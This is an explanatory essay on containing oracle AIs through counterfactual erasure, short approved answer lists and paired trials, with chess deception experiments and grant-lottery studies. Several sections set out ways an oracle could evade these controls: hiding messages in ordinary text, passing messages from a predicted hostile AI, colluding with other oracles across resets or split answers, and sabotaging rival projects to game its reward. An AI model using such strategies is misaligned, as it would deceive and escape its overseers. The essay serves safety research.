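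A counterfactual answer can be the wrong one for a sales forecast. Suppose a chain of toyshops publishes a forecast of next month's sales of a toy, and the publicity attracts extra buyers equal to 30 per cent of the number forecast. Without any forecast, 10,000 people would want the toy. A counterfactual oracle answers 10,000, the chain orders that many, and 13,000 people come to buy one. The chain needs the self-consistent forecast of about 14,300, which includes the buyers the forecast itself attracts, because it wants to know how many customers will actually come. If the manager had kept the forecast private and used it only to order stock, 10,000 would have been correct.

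The chain can sometimes rephrase its question. Its staff could choose a figure, say 14,000, and commit to publishing it whether or not the draw erases the oracle's answer. They would then ask the oracle how many toys the chain will sell after publishing 14,000. If the oracle answers 14,200, the staff can use that number privately to order stock. The publicity still affects sales, but the oracle did not influence the published figure.

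The usefulness of a forecast also depends on what people do after an erasure. The officials know when the draw has erased a forecast, and they may take precautions because they have no warning. If they always impose distancing after an erasure, the oracle correctly predicts 800 cases. In a normal episode they then read a forecast of 800, see no emergency and do nothing, so 5,000 people need treatment. To get useful warnings, the officials must be willing to carry on as usual after an erasure, which is when doing so is most dangerous. They may be unwilling to take that risk in a severe epidemic.

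Heitzig objects that the premise "nobody reads this" is false once somebody reads the answer. This applies to both the sales forecast and the start-up. In a worked version of the start-up example, the business has a 40 per cent chance of success if the oracle gives no answer. If the founder and her investors hear "40 per cent", they become less confident, and the chance falls to about 31 per cent. Heitzig would rather ask the oracle what will happen once people have read its answer, and have it report a set of probabilities if several would be self-consistent.

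The best reply to Heitzig is that people who want a warning or a baseline, such as the officials and the doctor, are asking what would happen without the answer. Heitzig's own method also starts from a baseline with no answer, and every set it can report includes that baseline. But the founder wants to know her actual chances, and the reply doesn't cover that. Heitzig is right about questions like hers, unless she can work out separately how much the answer will change her chances.

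### Asking again, and other people's oracles

When the draw erases an answer, the overseer will be tempted to put the same question to a second oracle. Armstrong and O'Rourke forbid this, because the first oracle may anticipate it. Let E₁ and E₂ be the events that the draws erase the first and second oracles' answers, and let F be the number of people who need hospital treatment. The officials want to know E(F | E₁, E₂), the expected number if they read neither answer. The first oracle's score depends only on E₁, so it reports

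E(F | E₁) = P(E₂ | E₁) × E(F | E₁, E₂) + (1 − P(E₂ | E₁)) × E(F | E₁, not E₂).

With a 1 per cent erasure rate, the second oracle usually delivers the warning and the officials act on it. The first oracle therefore reports

0.01 × 5,000 + 0.99 × 800 = 842.

In 99 of 100 episodes, the officials read the first oracle's answer and don't consult the second. They relax because the forecast is 842 cases, and 5,000 cases occur.

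The overseer could fix this by scoring the first oracle only if the second draw is also an erasure. The first oracle's best answer would then be 5,000 again, but the oracle would be scored only once in 10,000 questions. It is simpler to leave an erased question unanswered until the outcome is known, though this means accepting the full harm of withholding an urgent answer.

The same problem can arise between groups that don't know about each other. A comment on *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* describes a hypothetical case in which several groups each build an oracle to predict the stock market, each with its own random draw. When one group's draw erases its oracle's answer, the other groups still read theirs, so each oracle learns from outcomes that the others have influenced.

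The company that would make a profit of 6 if nobody read a forecast shows how large the effect can be. Suppose two investment firms each ask their own oracle about it, and each erases 1 per cent of the answers independently. When the first firm's draw erases an answer, the second firm nearly always reads its own forecast and trades on it. Assume that this affects the profit as much as publication did in Armstrong and O'Rourke's experiment. If both oracles settle on the same forecast o, then

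o = 0.01 × 6 + 0.99 × (0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × o),

which gives o ≈ 10.4. A single counterfactual oracle would answer 6, and the self-consistent answer is 10.5. The two firms have almost completely undone the effect of erasure, although each followed the rules. Where several answers are self-consistent, such a pair could settle near any of them.

A shared draw would solve this by erasing both firms' answers at the same time. The oracles would then learn only from cases where nobody had read a forecast, and both would answer 6. But competitors would have to know about each other's oracles and agree on the draw, and they would all lose their forecasts at the same time.

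### The 2019 contest

So many restrictions might leave no valuable questions to ask. In *Contest* (2019), Stuart Armstrong offered $1,000 in prizes for suggestions: $350 for the best question to a counterfactual oracle, $350 for the best question to a low-bandwidth oracle, which picks its answer from a short list, and $300 for interesting ideas that didn't quite work. Entrants had to specify the length of the episode and explain how the scorer would calculate the outcome.

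Wei Dai won the first prize. According to *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!* (Armstrong, 2020), the best suggestions used the oracle to speed up difficult human work by predicting what people would have achieved on their own. One of Wei Dai's entries asked the oracle to predict the best posts that would appear on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, over some future period if nobody saw its answer. In an erased episode, researchers write posts as usual, readers vote on them, and a program measures how closely the oracle's text resembles the most popular ones. In a normal episode, researchers can read the predicted posts at the start of the period and build on them.

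The entry fits the design well. Researchers would write the posts anyway, so when an episode is erased they lose little except the oracle's help. The text should be fairly safe to read, because it resembles what they would have written. The weak points are the scoring and the shortage of examples. Wei Dai noted that the oracle might find text that fools the program measuring similarity, in which case the overseer would need a cruder measure. If researchers asked one question a month and 1 per cent of episodes were erased, the first score would take more than eight years on average, so the oracle would have to learn mostly from older posts. In a later post, Wei Dai added that an oracle that can't predict people exactly might approximate them with something that writes like a person but has different values.

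In another entry, Wei Dai extended the idea by proposing to ask for future newspaper articles, which could warn of disasters. But the scorer can't grade the forecast of any disaster severe enough to destroy the oracle or the scorer, so a newspaper forecast without a catastrophe might give false reassurance. Another entrant proposed asking the open questions on Metaculus, a public forecasting website, and scoring the oracle by the points its forecasts would have earned there. This use is less ambitious, but it easily meets the rules for admissible questions because the website already decides how each question turned out.

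The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger suggested a way to get answers beyond what people could produce alone. In an erased episode, a person answers the question with the oracle's help on smaller questions, and the scorer compares the person's answer with the oracle's. The oracle thus learns to predict what a person with an oracle would conclude. As the oracle improves, the person gets better help and gives better answers for it to predict.

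Wei Dai asked whether the oracle might then slant its answers to the smaller questions to make the person's final answer easier to predict. Paul Christiano replied that an oracle that maximizes only its score on the current question would gain nothing by doing so, and that one with wider goals would be a problem in any version of the design. Hubinger considered rewarding the oracle only when the draw erased all the smaller answers too, but people would then have to do all the work by hand. If every question led to three smaller ones, there would be 59,049 questions ten levels down. Armstrong awarded Hubinger $50 for the proposal and Christiano $50 for the critique.

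### Text from a hostile future AI

A contestant called cousin_it won $150 for finding a flaw in questions that ask for long texts. His own entry asked the oracle to predict the most useful message that its owner would write a week later if the oracle stayed silent. He pointed out that a hostile AI might write the message instead, if it took control during that week in the world where nobody had read the oracle's answer. An accurate oracle would predict the AI's message, and people in the present would then read a text by an AI that does not yet exist. The text might look like a research result and lead them to build the AI sooner.

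If the forecasts overlap in time, the message could travel back further. Suppose a hostile AI writes a text in April, and an oracle in March predicts it. If people in March read the prediction and build the AI early, an oracle in February that predicts a text from March may reproduce something the AI wrote. Armstrong called this the "bucket chain", and cousin_it thought it could stretch back decades.

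The argument assumes that a hostile AI will arise within the forecast period without any help from the oracle's answer, that it will control the text the scorer uses, and that the oracle can predict that text in detail. The AI must also care enough about a world other than its own to give something up for it, and not every AI would. In its own world the answer was erased because of the draw, so its message can only bring about an earlier AI in the world where the draw went the other way. Wei Dai compared this to counterfactual mugging, a thought experiment in which an agent loses a coin toss and must decide whether to pay, knowing that if it had won the toss, it would have received a prize only if it was the kind of agent that pays after losing.

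The oracle also gains by predicting the hostile text instead of an ordinary one only if the risk of a takeover is fairly high. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1. Human writing is hard to predict, so the best ordinary text might earn 0.3 on average, while a hostile AI could make its own text easy enough to predict to earn the full 1. If the chance of a takeover is q, the ordinary text earns 0.3 × (1 − q) on average and the hostile text earns q, so the hostile text scores higher only if q is above about 23 per cent. This is only partly reassuring, because the oracle could hide a short message in an otherwise ordinary text and lose very little of its score. In a later post, Wei Dai also warns that a hostile AI or government might take over the reward signal itself and offer the oracle far more than 1.

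One precaution the contestants discussed is to ask only about the near future. If a hostile AI has a 1 per cent chance of arising each month, a question about the coming month carries up to a 1 per cent risk of a contaminated answer, against about 0.03 per cent for a question about the next day. Another is never to use an oracle while the forecast period of an earlier one is still running, which would break the chain. But cousin_it observed that this would need worldwide coordination and people would be tempted to cheat, and concluded that nobody should use oracles that give long answers. Wei Dai found this too categorical, since such oracles might still be the best option in some circumstances.

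A later, less restrictive suggestion in the same discussion is that everyone stops using oracles for N days after the draw erases an N-day forecast. Nobody then reads any oracle's answers during the forecast period, so no message can pass from one oracle to the next. Owners could insure against the interruption, which should be cheap because erasure is rare. cousin_it called this suggestion a big improvement, though it doesn't stop a hostile AI that arises independently within the N days from writing a message directly.

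Several oracles with separate draws might cause the problem even without such an AI. Each could write a text that leads its readers to build a system that rewards the others. This requires oracles that expect others like them to reason the same way, and that act on that expectation without communicating. A shared draw would remove the opportunity, because nobody would read any of the texts when the scores counted. But this works only if the oracles are confident that the draw covers every other oracle. Shorter answers would reduce the danger in all these cases, since a single number leaves much less room for a hidden message than a month of research posts.

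## Choosing from a short list of approved answers

In Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design, the low-bandwidth oracle, the overseer writes a list of answers in advance, leaves out any that might be dangerous, and lets the oracle pick one. The oracle therefore can't send long messages. People read every answer, so the design needs no erasure events.

In the extreme case, the list contains only "yes" and "no", and Armstrong and O'Rourke think either word is highly unlikely to get an oracle released. For longer answers, they suggest that the overseer estimate the length of the shortest harmful message and allow only shorter messages. Bandwidth here means the amount of information in an answer, measured in bits. One bit can distinguish between 2 options, five bits between 32, and ten bits between 1,024.

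Unlike a counterfactual oracle, a low-bandwidth oracle may still have a reason to manipulate its readers, but it can't do so using only the approved answers. In the pessimistic model, it would still choose the escape answer e if e were on the list, so the design's safety depends on the vetting that keeps e off. In return, the overseer can use and score every answer, so scores build up much faster than they do with rare erasures.

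### How the list and the reward define the question

The overseer need not put the question into words. Suppose the list L contains the companies on a stock exchange, and the overseer wants to know whose stock will do best over the next week. The oracle names a company o, people act on the answer, and at the end of the week the overseer ranks the stocks by performance. The reward is

R(o) = (|L| − r(o)) / (|L| − 1)

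where |L| is the number of companies and r(o) is the rank of the named stock, counting the best as 1. With five companies, the rewards from first place to last are 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.

The choice of reward affects which stock the oracle picks from the list. Suppose one of the five stocks is equally likely to finish first or last, while another always finishes second. Under the formula, the first stock gets an average reward of 0.5 and the second gets 0.75, so the oracle picks a stock that never finishes first. An overseer who wants the stock most likely to finish first should set the reward to 1 for first place and 0 for any other place, while one who wants the highest average return should use the return itself as the reward.

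Armstrong and O'Rourke add that a sufficiently intelligent oracle could work out the reward without being told. The overseer could then use it for goals that people can't define but would recognise. An oracle that can predict its overseer's tastes can presumably also predict how the overseer will react to each item on the list, which makes the vetting harder.

The 2019 contest produced several questions of this kind. In one entry to *Contest*, Wei Dai proposed asking for the most serious bug in a program. The list pairs every location in the code with every type of bug. Experts search the location the oracle names for the type of bug it names, and the oracle gets a larger reward if the bug they find is more serious. According to *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!*, William_S and Wei Dai shared the prize for this category, William_S for using an oracle to criticise plans and Wei Dai for using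 one to predict crime. In the crime entry, the oracle names a place on Earth and somewhere to look there, such as a basement or a browser history. Investigators search it, and the reward depends on the seriousness of the crime they uncover. Wei Dai noted that this could support a minimally intrusive police state.

The list for the crime question is long. If the world's land were divided into squares 100 metres across, with ten places to look in each, the list would contain about 150 billion answers, and each answer would carry about 37 bits. Nobody could vet these individually, so the overseer would have to argue that answers of this kind are harmless in general. That is plausible for map references, but it is a weaker safeguard than reading the whole list.

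### Answers that make themselves right

A bug is in the code whether or not the oracle names it. A stock's performance, on the other hand, may depend on the answer, because investors who read a recommendation may buy the stock and push up its price. Armstrong and O'Rourke call a question top answer preserving if giving the answer does not change which answer is best. The list must include a blank answer, ∅, which stands for the oracle saying nothing. The condition is then

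arg max E(R(o′) | o = ∅) = arg max E(R(o′))

where "arg max" means the answer o′ on the list with the highest expected reward. The left side grades each possible answer by what would happen if the oracle stayed silent. The right side grades each by what would happen if the oracle actually gave it. When the two sides agree, a low-bandwidth oracle gives the same answer as a counterfactual one.

Suppose two stocks, A and B, would return 5 and 4 per cent over the week if the oracle said nothing. With two companies, the formula gives a score of 1 for naming the better performer, A, and 0 for naming B.

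| Effect of being named | Stock named | Return of A | Return of B | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds half a point | A | 5.5% | 4% | 1 |
| Adds half a point | B | 5% | 4.5% | 0 |
| Adds three points | A | 8% | 4% | 1 |
| Adds three points | B | 5% | 7% | 1 |

If being named adds half a point to a stock's return, only A is a correct answer, and the question is top answer preserving. If it adds three points, whichever stock the oracle names will win, so the reward gives it no reason to prefer A. This happens once the effect of being named exceeds the gap between the stocks, which is one point here. On a longer list, any stock whose unread return is close enough to the leader's could win by being named.

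Rewarding the return itself can make this worse. If being named by the oracle raises the price of B, a small company, by six points and the price of A by three, then naming B earns 10 and naming A earns 8, so the oracle has an incentive to choose the stock that publicity affects most.

Armstrong and O'Rourke consider these the worst questions for a low-bandwidth oracle, because the oracle determines the outcome instead of describing it. A short list limits how many outcomes the oracle can bring about, but not how much harm each one does. In the earlier bank example, an oracle restricted to the answers "run" and "no run" could still destroy the bank by answering "run". Vetting therefore has to cover both the text of each answer and what people will do after reading it.

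The contestant cousin_it raised a related objection to an entry in which the oracle picks the best action from a list written by people, and judges later score the consequences. If a hostile AI is about to emerge and one of the listed actions would stop it, the oracle may instead choose another that lets the hostile AI win and give the oracle the maximum reward, even though people wrote every option. Settling the reward quickly would help, because the hostile AI would have to take control before the judges gave their score, but the judges would then see only the early consequences.

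### Rewards that end with the episode

Even if every answer on the list is safe, a series of them can be unsafe. An oracle that cared about its reward over many questions might accept low scores for a while to steer its overseer through a series of individually harmless steps. For example, it might recommend a certain supplier in January, a certain engineer in March and a certain software update in June. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore insist that the oracle care only about the reward for its next answer.

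Häggström (2018), in *Strategies for an unfriendly oracle AI with reset button*, asks whether an unfriendly AI could get around a stricter arrangement that the philosopher Toby Ord proposed. The oracle answers only yes or no, and its operators reset it after every answer. A reset removes the oracle's memory of earlier answers, so it can't simply continue a message where it left off, but the oracle's goals stay the same. If those goals extended beyond the episode, the oracle might work out what its earlier and later copies would say and play its part in a shared plan. An episodic reward would remove the motive for such a plan, so resets and episodic rewards work better together than either does alone.

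Using several oracles creates the same problem within a single question. Suppose the overseer trusts any message of up to five bits but asks a question with 1,024 possible answers, so the answer takes ten bits. One oracle could supply the first five bits and another the last five. The overseer has vetted the 32 first halves and the 32 second halves, but nobody has vetted the 1,024 messages they can form together. If the overseer scores the oracles only after reading both halves, each can contribute part of a dangerous message. When that message leads to their release, both receive more reward than they would have earned with honest answers.

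The arrangement is much safer if the overseer can check the first half on its own. Suppose a fault lies in one of 1,024 sections of a program, arranged in 32 groups of 32. The first oracle names a group, engineers confirm that the fault is in it, and the overseer rewards the oracle and shuts it down. After that, the second oracle names a section within the group. The first oracle can't gain reward from anything the second one adds, and the second can reach only the 32 messages that begin with a correct first half. The same approach fails for a lock with 1,024 combinations that opens only for the whole combination, because half a combination can't be tested.

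Another entrant in *Contest* suggested asking several oracles the same question and discarding their answers unless they all agreed, expecting honest oracles to agree and dishonest ones to lie in different ways. A reader replied that dishonest oracles might also agree, since one lie might earn the highest reward. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, which adapts part of a technical report by Eric Drexler, is more optimistic. It examines the conditions that would make collusion a losing strategy even for a selfish superintelligent system, and concludes that overseers can readily prevent collusion among question-answering systems. This conclusion is more plausible for many different systems that check one another's work than for two copies of one system, each holding half of an answer, when nobody can check either half separately.

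### Chess as a test of advice

A chess move is a low-bandwidth answer. A typical position offers around 30 legal moves, so naming one takes about five bits. *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?* (2026) measured how much a weaker chess program gains from a strong one's honest suggestions. Without help, the weaker program scored an average of 0.51 points per game, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as half. One suggestion raised this to 0.66 or 0.71, depending on the method for choosing when to give it, and two raised it to 0.822.

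The timing of a suggestion also carries information. Choosing which of 40 turns to speak on adds about five bits, so a single suggestion carries about ten. An overseer who wants to limit an oracle's bandwidth should therefore fix the time of the answer as well as the list of approved answers.

In these games the weaker program could trust its adviser, but *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2021) proposes experiments in which the player can't. At the start of each game, the player is randomly given either a friendly oracle, which tries to help it win, or an "anti-aligned" one, which tries to make it lose. Both are far stronger at chess than the player, who knows the odds of getting each type but not which one it has. An anti-aligned oracle is likely enough that the player would do better to ignore the oracle than to always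 obey it. At first all the participants would be programs trained over millions of games, and people could later take the player's place.

The main measurement is the lowest probability of the oracle being friendly at which the player benefits from listening to it. If obeying a friendly oracle raises the chance of winning from 50 to 70 per cent, and obeying a hostile one lowers it to 20, blind obedience helps only when the oracle is friendly more than 60 per cent of the time. A player who can recognise some of the bad advice can benefit at lower odds. Miller and colleagues would find a threshold of 20 per cent more encouraging than one of 40, because players could then use advice from less trustworthy sources. To see whether the advice has any effect, they would make the player commit to a move before hearing it and then choose between that move and the oracle's suggestions.

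A game with doors illustrates when a friendly oracle can prove itself. One door hides a great prize, another a small prize, and the rest nothing. The player opens two doors, and the oracle suggests one before each choice. If friendly oracles are common enough, a friendly oracle points to the great prize first, and the player who finds it trusts the second suggestion. A hostile oracle won't copy this behaviour, because it would lose more by giving away the great prize than it could gain later. Game theorists call this a separating equilibrium, since the two types behave differently and the player can tell them apart.

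Now suppose one door hides a trap that works only if the player opens it second, and that does far more harm than the great prize does good. A hostile oracle will point to the great prize first to earn the player's trust, and then to the trap. Past good advice is therefore evidence of friendliness only if the adviser could not expect to gain more from a later betrayal.

Miller and colleagues ran no trials, but volunteers later tried a similar idea on a small scale. According to LessWrong's *Chess* page, a contributor called Zane posted *Lying to chess players for alignment* in October 2023. Zane later organised two games. In each, a weak player faced a computer opponent with help from three stronger players, two of whom were secretly trying to make the player lose. The advisers could argue freely in a chat, so they could convey much more information than a list of moves would allow.

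| | First game | Second game |
|---|---|---|
| Player | rated roughly 800–900 | new to chess |
| Advisers | rated roughly 1500–1600 | rated roughly 1900 |
| Computer opponent | about 1200–1300, by Zane's estimate | officially 1400, probably weaker |
| Time limit | 3 hours | 3 hours |
| Result | player won | player lost |

The first result is less encouraging than it looks, because the winner afterwards thought one of the deceivers was 70 per cent likely to be the honest adviser. The deceivers had mostly recommended good moves in the first half of the game to gain trust, and the computer then made simple mistakes before the deceivers could do much damage. In the second game the player, short of time, captured a rook on a deceiver's advice and immediately lost the queen. The honest adviser had called the capture a horrible blunder. The player had also misunderstood the rules, expecting one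 liar instead of two, and sometimes confused the notation for moves. The wider gap in skill may have made deception easier, but two games aren't enough to separate that effect from the others.

In *AI debate*, Willis (2023) tried a shorter version, playing both an honest and a deceptive AI while readers questioned them about a single chess position. One reader, rated about 1450, questioned both at length and even bluffed about planning to ignore them. This reader decided with 75 per cent confidence that the deceptive AI was the honest one, and played the move it recommended. A chess program rated that move at −2, a clear disadvantage, and the honest AI's move at +2, a clear advantage. The reader had never asked about the reply that refuted the move, and said afterwards that 75 per cent had been far too confident. Another reader, rated about 1400, asked no questions and leaned towards the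 honest AI because the deceptive one had skipped some of the opponent's options.

Even honest advice can be hard to use. In *When Expert Advice Fails to Reduce the Productivity Gap* (2025), tournament players evaluated positions from past games and could revise their evaluations after seeing a stronger or weaker adviser's answer. The gap between weaker and stronger players did not shrink, although good advice could have narrowed it.

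### Answers that no outcome settles

Chess moves can be scored clearly, because every game ends in a result and a strong program can grade each move. Many of the questions an overseer would most like to ask can't be scored this way, even years later. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking the oracle to pick the research project most likely to succeed from a list covering fields such as machine learning, biotechnology and economics.

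Suppose the overseer funds the research project the oracle chose, and two years later the team has published four good papers but abandoned its original goal. To judge the oracle's choice, the overseer would need to know what the other teams would have done with the money, which they never received. With stocks, the overseer can calculate r(o) because every stock on the list has a price at the end of the week, whichever one the oracle named. The same formula doesn't work for research projects, because only the funded project has a result and the overseer has no other results to rank it against.

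The overseer could instead reward the oracle whenever the funded project meets a fixed target, such as three published papers. The oracle would then earn the most reward by picking the project most likely to reach the target, which may be the least ambitious on the list. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest funding a second project, chosen at random, and rewarding the oracle according to how much better the project it chose performs.

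## Why a chosen option cannot be judged alone

An overseer who funds one research project never sees what the others would have done with the money, and the same difficulty arises in any choice between options. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, sets out a standard notation for it and credits the notation mainly to the statistician Donald Rubin. Take a unit u, such as a pupil or a plot of land, and two treatments, t and c, that it could receive. The unit has two potential outcomes: Y_t(u), the result if it gets t, and Y_c(u), the result if it gets c. The effect of t on u is the difference

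Y_t(u) − Y_c(u).

Once a unit receives treatment t, we can observe its outcome under t but never its outcome under the alternative. Holland calls this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. In one of his examples, a fourth-grade pupil takes a test after a year on a new arithmetic course. The school will never know what the same child would have scored after a year on the ordinary course.

On this definition, every effect is relative to some alternative, even if the alternative is to do nothing. So if the recommended project produced results worth 10, the overseer cannot judge the oracle without also knowing what else the money would have bought.

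Holland describes two general ways around the problem. One is to assume that two units, or the same unit at two times, would respond alike. People do this whenever they flick a light switch and conclude that it controls the lamp. The other is to estimate the average effect over many units instead of the effect on one, randomly choosing which units get t.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's remedy combines elements of both. The overseer also funds a second project, chosen at random, and rewards the oracle according to the difference between the two projects' results. The overseer must assume that the second project does as well with its own grant as it would have done with the first project's grant.

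### Paying for the difference

Suppose the list contains three projects, A, B and C, whose results would be worth 10, 6 and 5 on average. If the oracle names A, the second grant goes to B or C with equal probability.

| Project named | Mean value | Mean value of the random rival | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| B | 6 | 7.5 | −1.5 |
| C | 5 | 8 | −3 |

For a list of n projects, let m be the mean value of the named project and S the sum of all the mean values. The others average (S − m)/(n − 1), so the expected score is

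m − (S − m)/(n − 1) = (nm − S)/(n − 1).

Since n and S are the same for every answer, the score rises with m, and the oracle scores highest by naming the best project. It would also name the best project if the overseer simply rewarded it with the value of the project it named. Under that simpler reward, A would lead B by 4 points. Under this score the lead is 6, because an oracle that names B leaves A in the draw as a possible alternative.

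If the ranking of the answers is the same either way, the main reason to pay for a second project is that the overseer may have no scale for judging one alone. Few people could say what counts as a good result from two years of work on an unusual idea in biotechnology, so a score of 10 might be excellent or might be what any project would have produced. The difference in scores has a natural zero, because an oracle that named projects at random would average (4.5 − 1.5 − 3)/3 = 0. A positive average over many questions is therefore evidence that the oracle chooses better than chance. Comparing two projects is also easier than judging one alone, and Armstrong and O'Rourke allow the comparison to be entirely subjective.

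If the overseer recorded only which project won, and the oracle earned a fixed reward for each win, the oracle could favour a project with a lower mean value. Suppose one project is safe and always worth 6, another is a gamble worth 20 with probability 0.4 and otherwise nothing, and the many others on the list are always worth 5. The gamble has the higher mean, 8, but it beats a project worth 5 only 40 per cent of the time, while the safe project nearly always wins. The oracle would therefore name the safe project.

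The comparison can also remove luck that both projects share, such as a strike at the university or a change in what journals will publish. Let s² be the variance of a single project's result and r the correlation between the two results. The variance of the difference is

2s²(1 − r),

which is below s² only if r is above one half. If s is 4 points and r is 0.8, the difference has a standard deviation of about 2.5. If r is 0.2, it is about 5.1, which is worse than no comparison at all. Two teams that share a building, equipment and reviewers might have a high enough correlation. A machine learning project and an economics project, both of which could appear on Armstrong and O'Rourke's list, probably don't. The oracle's best answer stays the same, but at r = 0.2 an oracle that learns from its scores would need about 1.6 times as many of them. The random draw adds further noise, because the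 rival may be strong or weak.

Subtraction also removes some of what an oracle could gain by influencing the world. If its reward were the value of the named project alone, it would gain from anything that makes results look good, such as lenient judges or a larger budget for the whole programme, and might choose its answer to bring about such changes. With subtraction, a change that adds 3 points to both projects leaves the difference at 4.5, so the oracle gains nothing from it. The protection is only partial, because a change that doubles both results also doubles the difference, to 9, and one that helps only the recommended project raises the reward by the full amount.

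### Which rival to fund

A score of zero means the named project was as good as the average of the rest of the list, so a project's score depends on which other projects are listed. If the overseer adds seven worthless projects to A, B and C, the expected score for naming B rises from −1.5 to (60 − 21)/9, or about 4.3, although B is no better than before.

An overseer who wants to know whether the oracle is worth consulting could use a more demanding rival, the project they would have funded without advice. If that project is B, the oracle earns 4 for naming A, −1 for naming C, and 0 for naming B, in which case no second trial is needed. The score then measures what the advice adds. The overseer must record their own choice before reading the oracle's answer, since the answer might otherwise influence it.

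Choosing the rival project at random makes it harder for the oracle to arrange for that project to fail, because the oracle can't tell in advance which project its candidate will face. It also means that a project sometimes gets funded that neither the oracle nor the overseer would have picked, which could show that both were wrong about it.

Comparing a funded project with an unfunded one addresses another question, whether the money helps. In 2013 the Health Research Council of New Zealand began to award some grants by lottery among short-listed applicants. In *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity*, Barnett, Blakely and colleagues followed 88 researchers for an average of 3.8 years. Those with funding published at 0.95 times the rate of those without it (95 per cent interval 0.67 to 1.39) and collected citations at 1.06 times the rate (0.79 to 1.43). This comparison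 can't show whether the council picked the right people from the short list, because they were chosen at random.

### Costs, sabotage and partial judges

Rewarding the oracle by the difference creates an incentive that a simpler reward would not, because the oracle gains as much when the rival loses a point as when its own candidate gains one. Suppose the team behind B would use the prestige of a recommendation to hire staff away from whichever project got the second grant, reducing that project's result by 7 points. Naming B then gives the oracle 6 − (7.5 − 7) = 5.5, more than the 4.5 for naming A. The oracle names B, and the two grants together produce 6.5 points instead of 15.5.

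Helpful side effects distort the score too. Suppose A, if funded, would release software that adds 7 points to any other funded project. Naming A now earns 10 − 12.5 = −2.5, because the software raises the average of B and C to 12.5. If the oracle names B, the draw picks A half the time, when B gets 13 points against A's 10, and C the other half, when B gets 6 against C's 5. Naming B earns 2 on average, so the oracle passes over A, even though A has the highest score on its own and would improve the other projects.

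The overseer can limit both effects by funding projects that have little contact with each other. But these projects are also the least likely to be affected by the same chance events, so the comparison becomes less precise. It is probably better to keep the teams from learning which of them the oracle recommended, although this won't help with the software.

Judges who know which project the oracle recommended may score that project higher out of deference. If they add 2 points to whichever project the oracle names, its possible recommendations still rank in the same order, but an oracle that guesses at random appears to be worth 2 points instead of zero. A bonus that varies between projects is more harmful, because it rewards the oracle for naming the project whose recommendation will most impress the judges. Hiding the recommendation from the judges prevents both problems.

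The second trial also uses money that could have gone to the next best project. In the example with three projects the loss is small, since a random rival to A is worth 5.5 on average, against 6 for B. With seven worthless projects added to the list, a random rival to A is worth only about 1.2, so the overseer gives up nearly 5 points per question. The overseer can reduce this loss by running the second trial in a random tenth of episodes and giving the oracle no reward in the rest. As with erasure, this shrinks the expected reward without changing the best answer, provided the oracle can't predict which episodes will count.

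### A jury against a lottery drum

The Volkswagen Foundation, a German research funder, has run something close to the paired design, with a jury in place of the oracle. Its programme "Experiment!" funded risky ideas in the natural sciences, life sciences and engineering with up to 120,000 euros each. Walsweer's *Give Chance a Chance* describes the first round with a lottery, in autumn 2017. The foundation received 594 applications and shortlisted 119. The jury chose 17 to fund and rejected 34. The foundation then put the other 85, including the jury's 17 choices, into a drum and drew 17. Five of these were already among the jury's choices, so the foundation funded 29 projects in all.

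Chance alone would produce three or four such duplicates. Each one compares a project with itself and so gives no information about the jury, which is a reason to leave the recommended project out of the draw.

The two groups had much the same outcomes. Knoke, in *Everyone is equal in the lottery drum*, reports that they did not differ in patent applications or articles, and that 60 per cent of the projects in each group produced publications. DORA's *Insights on Partial Randomization in Research Funding* (2025), an account of a talk by one of the programme's directors, reports that the effects on later funding and careers were also very similar.

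The comparison does not show that the jury had no skill. The lottery drew only from applications that the jury considered fundable, so the comparison tests the jury's final choice but not its ability to spot weak proposals. The groups were also small. *Riskante Forschung und teilrandomisierte Begutachtungsverfahren* (Röbbecke and Simon, 2023) lists 117 grants over the four lottery rounds, about half of them decided by lot. With 58 projects in each group, a true gap of 15 percentage points in the share that publish could easily go undetected. Publications are also an odd measure for a programme that accepted failure as a legitimate result. If the jury chose more daring projects, those projects might publish no more than the others and still be the better choices.

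Röbbecke and Simon also surveyed 123 grantees. Seventy per cent feared that lotteries might select weaker projects, though the later comparison does little to support this. Fifty-three per cent thought that a grant won by lot might bring less prestige. If so, the careers of the two groups could diverge for reasons unrelated to the projects.

### Research ideas before and after the work

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) ran a more tightly controlled trial comparing research ideas from human experts with ideas from an AI agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. Each of 43 researchers in natural language processing chose preferred topics and received one idea at random from those topics. Nineteen got a human idea and 24 an AI idea. They spent about 103 hours each carrying out the ideas and wrote short papers, which 58 reviewers scored from 1 to 10 without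 knowing where the ideas came from. Reviewers in an earlier study had scored the same ideas before they were carried out.

| Average score | Human ideas | AI ideas | AI minus human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness, predicted before the work | 4.83 | 6.00 | +1.17 |
| Effectiveness, judged after the work | 4.78 | 4.13 | −0.66 |
| Overall, before the work | 4.60 | 5.38 | +0.79 |
| Overall, after the work | 3.97 | 3.41 | −0.56 |

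With one average score per idea, the differences after the work are small enough to be chance. Si and colleagues therefore also subtracted each idea's score before the work from its score after it. On effectiveness, the AI ideas fell by 1.8 points more than the human ones, which chance would rarely produce. This result is probably clearer because the gap is larger, 1.8 points instead of the 0.7 between scores after the work. Si and colleagues instead credit the removal of differences in quality between ideas. But they found only a weak correlation between most scores before and after the work, and by the variance formula, subtraction adds noise when the correlation is weak. The 1.8-point gap also measures how far reviewers had overrated the AI ideas, not which ideas were better.

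For an overseer, the most useful finding is that an estimate can be a poor substitute for a trial. Someone who carried out only the human ideas and relied on the reviewers' predictions for the AI ideas would have concluded that the AI ideas were 1.2 points more effective. The direction of the difference in the real trial is probably correct, though people spent about 20 per cent longer on the human ideas, which may account for part of the difference.

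The trial cost roughly $123,000, not counting computing. Si and colleagues paid $20 an hour for about 4,400 hours of work, a $600 bonus to each of the 43 researchers, and $50 for each of 181 reviews.

### When only one option can be tried

Sometimes nobody can run the second trial. A city either evacuates before a storm or it doesn't, and a surgeon can't both operate and not operate on the same patient. The overseer then needs a substitute for the missing outcome.

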